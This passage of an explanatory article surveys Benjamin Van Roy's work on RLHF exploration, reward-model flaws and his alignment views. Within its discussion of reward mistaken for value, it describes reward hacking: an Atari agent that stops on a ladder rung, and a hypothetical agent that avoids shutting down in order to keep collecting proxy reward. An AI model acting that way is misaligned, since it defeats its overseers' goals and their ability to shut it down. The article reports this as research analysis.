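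Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed exploration, but its selection rule is much closer to infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Unlike Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, the rule does not weigh information against regret. One possible reason it works better here is that the language model keeps improving, so fewer of its 16 responses are poor. The 2026 experiments do not include double Thompson sampling, so they cannot show which rule is better in the new setting.

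### The affirmative nudge

In step 5, the algorithm compares responses in pairs and gives each response a signal of p − ½, where p is its predicted probability of winning. If p is 0.8 for one response, its signal is +0.3 and the other's is −0.3. A positive signal makes the language model more likely to write that response again, and a negative one makes it less likely. A penalty also keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

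Most of these pairs don't require a person to choose between the responses. For each prompt, the algorithm uses the pair the person compared and the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then repeats the update on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model to compare responses.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Developers can go back to a version from before the collapse or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both remedies led to worse results in the team's tests. The team instead added a small positive number ε to every signal, making it p − ½ + ε. For illustration, an ε of 0.05 would change the signals in the example to +0.35 and −0.25. This "affirmative nudge" prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

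The paper supports the nudge with experiments and does not derive it from theory. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, including bad ones that the model has never generated. The nudge tilts training towards responses that the model has generated.

### A measured tenfold gain

The experiments started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been trained on example responses but had not yet undergone RLHF. The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The team used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated the choices. The team measured success by win rate, the average probability that the simulator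 would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's.

The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair for comparison | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model | Random | Reward model first, then language model, after all choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest retrained model | Random | Both models retrained from the start every 400 batches (25,600 choices) |
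| Online RLHF | The current model | Random | Both models after every batch of 64 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | Highest variance | Both models and the ensemble after every batch of 64 |

Information-directed exploration had the highest win rates. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at twofold to fivefold.

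The tenfold figure combines the effects of online updates, the nudge and the choice of questions. The advantage from the choice of questions alone, shown by comparing the last two rows of the table, is smaller. The tenfold figure is also measured against offline RLHF, the weakest of the four algorithms, so a developer who already retrains periodically would gain less than tenfold by switching.

### The thousandfold projection

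Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only one million choices to match offline RLHF on one billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants for that algorithm, and then extended the curves.

The projection is very sensitive to b, which controls how fast the win rate approaches 100%. The gain grows from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If b were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

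The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, but in the 2024 experiments they appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward model. The 2026 reward model is far larger, which may postpone the levelling off, but nobody has shown that it prevents it. The thousandfold gain is therefore still an untested hypothesis, though the tenfold gain is a solid result within the simulation.

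### Simulated people and missing details

The simulator draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model uses the same formula to interpret them. Real people may choose in ways that the formula cannot describe. The simulator also scores the final models, so a response that exploits one of its quirks would count as an improvement. To make the choices hard to predict, the team used a simulator much larger than the models it was training, but this addresses neither problem.

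Real raters also take time to answer, and the online algorithm needs the answers from each round before it can write the next questions. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. With offline RLHF, thousands of people can work through all the questions at once. The online method saves labels but may not save as much time, and it needs more computation for each choice.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. The prompts are internal, and Asghari and colleagues write that their intention is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results".

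### Other results from 2026

Researchers elsewhere have tested related ideas, though none of the studies below replicates the DeepMind experiment. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a public system at ETH Zurich that collects responses from 30 open-weight language models and uses an epistemic neural network to decide which two responses to compare. They tested infomax and double Thompson sampling against simple rules and two new methods that pick pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The new methods did best overall and matched or beat earlier methods of building preference datasets with as little as a sixth of the data.

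This result counts against infomax as a general rule for choosing questions. But Melikidze and colleagues were building datasets from other models' responses, while the DeepMind algorithm collects feedback on responses from the model it is training. The two approaches also overlap, since Asghari and colleagues train their language model partly on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

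Theory has advanced separately. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) provides a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also considers which people to ask, which the DeepMind experiments leave out because a single simulator answers every question.

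Asghari and colleagues suggested choosing the prompts as well as the responses. In November, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested a version of this in *AERO*. Their algorithm requests a label only when ensemble members disagree enough about which of 20 responses is best. The ensemble labels the other prompts itself. These labels are used to train the language model but never the ensemble, which would otherwise learn to repeat its own mistakes.

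With up to 30,000 requested labels, AERO achieved higher win rates than three other online methods on small Llama and Qwen models, although its lead over the next-best method on Llama was small. The comparison did not include the DeepMind algorithm, and a reward model again replaced human raters. Singhal and colleagues have published their code.

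## Work on alignment, public positions and present roles

Asking better questions helps only if the reward model interprets the answers correctly. Since 2023, Van Roy and his co-authors have described two faults in how RLHF interprets people's choices. One arises when some options are nearly identical, and the other when people choose something for the sake of later rewards.

### A car and two buses

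Suppose half of a town's commuters choose the car and half the bus. The town then adds a second bus, identical to the first except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the shares should become 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, but the standard model of choice predicts 1/3 for each of the three. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the example to Gérard Debreu, who in 1960 used two recordings of the same piece of music.

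The model goes wrong because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. The car and the first bus start at even odds, so they have to stay even. The second bus is as attractive as the first, so all three each get a probability of 1/3.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which Van Roy co-wrote, showed that reward models make the same assumption. A reward model gives each response a score, r, and sets the probability that it is chosen at exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the available responses. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper's version of the bus example is a guess at someone's favourite pet, with the options "dog", "cat" and "feline". Such cases are common in language because there is nearly always another way to word the same answer.

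### How a majority can lose

Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Raters see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. To match these shares, the reward model has to score the minority's answer higher by ln(4/3), about 0.29. A language model trained on these scores will learn to write the less popular kind of answer. If raters see only one answer of each kind, the split is 60 to 40 and the popular answer correctly scores higher.

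Xu and colleagues derived a general condition for this failure, assuming that people are indifferent between answers of the kind they prefer. The majority loses if the popular kind's average share of the options, across all questions that offer both kinds, is larger than the majority's share of the population.

When each question offers two answers, the share is always one half, so any majority wins. If each question instead offers four answers and the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the share is 66%, and a 60% majority loses. This failure becomes more likely as the language model gets better at writing popular answers.

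The researchers also tested real language models on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more information. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether it had two options or four.

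The team trained reward models on 800 of these choices. When each question offered one answer from each system, the reward model identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%.

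The test was narrow, using one prompt, simulated raters and a mix of answers designed to expose the problem, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. They also acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual form of RLHF, where raters compare two answers at a time. It matters more when, for example, a customer-service worker picks one of several suggested replies and the developer trains on that choice.

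Some less common methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the whole range of people's preferences, uses the language model's log-probability of a response as its reward. If the popular answer and the unpopular one can each take ten forms, the model gives the popular answer 60% of the time, as it should. If the unpopular answer can take 100 forms, that share falls to 13%. Long answers can take more forms than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour longer answers.

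The paper leaves the design of a better algorithm to future work. It suggests converting each choice among several answers into pairwise choices, but warns that this may have its own flaws. The simplest conversion, in which the chosen answer beats every rejected one, does not help in the example above. Of 100 raters, the 40 in the minority each record two wins for their answer over the popular kind. The 60 in the majority each record only one win over the minority's answer, so the minority still leads by 80 to 60. Full rankings would work better here, because each majority rater would place both popular answers above the minority's, and the majority would lead by 120 to 80.

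### Near-copies in later research

Research in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has since shown that near-copies can distort rewards even when raters only compare pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores it can assign ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

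Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to A, 70% prefer A to C, and 55% prefer B to C. B's average preference rate is 57.5% and A's is 55%, so B ranks first. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 60% and lowers B's to 56.7%, so A ranks first even though the raters' preferences are the same.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses this problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, its method weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so near-copies split the weight between them. Developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

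*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes replacing the single reward score with a maximal lottery, a random mix of responses that raters prefer, on average, at least as often as any other mix. In a simulation, RLHF favoured one of two responses but switched to the other when a third became available, while the lottery did not switch. The paper describes this switch as a violation of IIA in the voting-theory sense, which requires that a group's ranking of two options not depend on a third. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' complaint that reward models assume IIA, because they use the term for fixed odds between two options.

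A reward model can also go against a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as helpfulness, as a voter. Earlier work had shown that a linear reward model can give the lower score to a response that every voter prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks can fail in the same way. A model with limited flexibility cannot fit every comparison, and the ones it gets wrong may include some on which all voters agree. For linear models, they ruled this out under idealized conditions, with comparisons spread evenly in all directions.

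The best evidence on how much near-copies matter in practice comes from Bakshi and colleagues' analysis of 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between related models were more one-sided than a single score per model implies. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

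To test the bus example more directly, Bakshi and colleagues gave AI judges three answers at a time. A near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but this changed the odds by only about 10%, and by less within a single prompt. Because a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, the researchers leave the effect on RLHF as a hypothesis. The flaw that Xu and colleagues described is real, but nobody has shown that it causes much harm in ordinary pairwise training.

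### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes the mistake of confusing reward with value, the future reward that a state leads to. For example, a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An assistant that assumes the person enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

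Let r be the true reward in each state and V the value under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average reward. A proxy reward r̂, the one the agent is actually trained on, conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which makes no difference to the agent's behaviour. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1, the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

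The paper's main example has three states. An agent in the common state can try to leave, but it succeeds with only a small probability at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it can stay or move on to the goal. After the goal, it returns to the common state. With a reward of 20 at the goal, a cost of 1 at the intermediate state and a 1/100 chance of leaving the common state, the figures are as follows (values are relative to the common state):

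| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

The proxy in the table gives a reward of 1 at the intermediate state and is otherwise correct. Under this proxy, the cycle averages 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, but staying at the intermediate state gives 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The degree of conflation is only about 0.10, and any degree above about 0.06 would have the same effect.

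The result depends on how hard it is to return to the goal. With a 1/15 chance of leaving the common state at each step, a cycle takes 17 steps on average, and the agent earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step under the proxy. This is more than it earns by staying, so it behaves as intended.

Marklund and colleagues proved that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets the worst possible result if the reward at the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The environment can depend on the degree of conflation, so the theorem does not imply that slight conflation is disastrous everywhere. In the environment in the table, for example, a degree of 0.05 would do no harm.

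### Where the confusion comes from

A second theorem shows how ordinary reward learning can produce conflation. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state. The reward in that state is the same for both, so the person chooses according to how promising the next states are. A standard algorithm treats choices as depending only on rewards already received, so it records the promise of each state as its reward. If the comparisons link all the states, conflation is complete, and the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

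A third theorem applies this to the three-state example. With a 1/100 chance of leaving the common state, the agent gets the worst result whenever the reward at the goal exceeds about 1.01. With a 1/15 chance, where the milder proxy did no harm, the threshold is still only about 1.08. With longer trajectories, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues as a practical example of this. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which people want an agent to shut down and the proxy rewards steps towards shutting down. The agent may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

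The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. They identify two warning signs for other environments, namely rewarding states that the agent cannot visit often and valuable but unrewarding states that it can visit often. They leave a general theorem and tests in real environments to future work.

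### Adding the value of the last state

Van Roy and Henrik Marklund, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already proposed a remedy. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a trajectory by the rewards along the way plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T).

The algorithm learns both r and V from people's choices, then trains the agent on r alone. Comparisons between trajectories that end in the same state are especially useful because the end values cancel. For example, someone who compares staying at the intermediate state for one step and for five will prefer one step, which shows that the state itself has a negative reward.

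Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right, but mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left makes it reappear on the right. This person may prefer that the robot move left. An earlier method, which scores actions by how they compare with the best available action, could wrongly infer that the left edge is rewarding. The new method can attribute the choice to a high V at the left edge and leave r unchanged.

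The paper's main theorem assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run, and that the person prefers one trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Under these assumptions, if r and V together explain all the person's preferences between trajectories, then r is correct, even if the imagined future is unrealistic.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger values slowed it further.

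The simulated people also chose by the same formula that the algorithm assumed. If people with mistaken beliefs instead judge each action against the best one, the method can still learn the wrong reward. The 2025 paper adds that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, which is a serious concern if conflating them slightly can cause harm.

### Stated positions on alignment

Van Roy states his views most clearly in *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes dated 1 December 2025. The notes begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Van Roy argues that the genie who granted the wish should have recognized its uncertainty about what the king wanted and asked, "are you really sure? even food?" In complex environments, he writes, nobody can gather enough data in advance to rule out severe misalignment,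 so a system should keep learning about the reward as it acts, especially when uncertainty creates a large risk.

He also expects people to need AI's help to give feedback, because comparing long trajectories takes too much effort. An AI could choose between two trajectories and give a short reason, and a person would only have to agree or disagree. Other options he discusses are debates between AIs with a human judge, and constitutional AI, in which people write principles and an AI applies them.

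In their March 2026 paper, Asghari and colleagues, including Van Roy, call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". Their experiments measured how often a simulator preferred the model's responses, which does not test this claim. Unlike the cautious genie in the lecture notes, the algorithm selects the pairs it is most uncertain about for feedback without considering how much harm a mistake would cause.

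Better exploration cannot correct a wrong model of how people choose either. The theorem on complete conflation assumes unlimited data, so an algorithm that learns faster under the same assumptions would learn the wrong reward sooner. Asghari and colleagues do suggest adding a learned value function, as in the 2024 remedy, to extend their work to long conversations and AI agents.

Neither the lecture notes nor the March 2026 paper takes a position on AI regulation or a pause in development, and Van Roy's web biography lists no signed statements on AI risk.

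### Present roles

Van Roy remains a professor at Stanford. In 2025 he received INFORMS's Philip McCord Morse Lectureship Award, which honours a spokesperson for operations research. The citation, in Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy receives Morse Lectureship Award from INFORMS* (2025), lists alignment among his contributions, along with reinforcement learning and sequential decision-making.

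He is also on the founding senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which has authority over the journal's scholarly decisions. The journal publishes mainly theoretical work on aligning superintelligent AI and welcomes negative results, such as impossibility theorems and counterexamples. He previously served on the boards of *Machine Learning*, *Operations Research* and other journals.

His current position at Google DeepMind is less clear. The journal's September 2026 announcement describes him as "founder and lead" of the Efficient Agent Team. A November 2026 copy of his web page describes the team's work in the past tense but does not indicate whether he has left or whether the team still exists.
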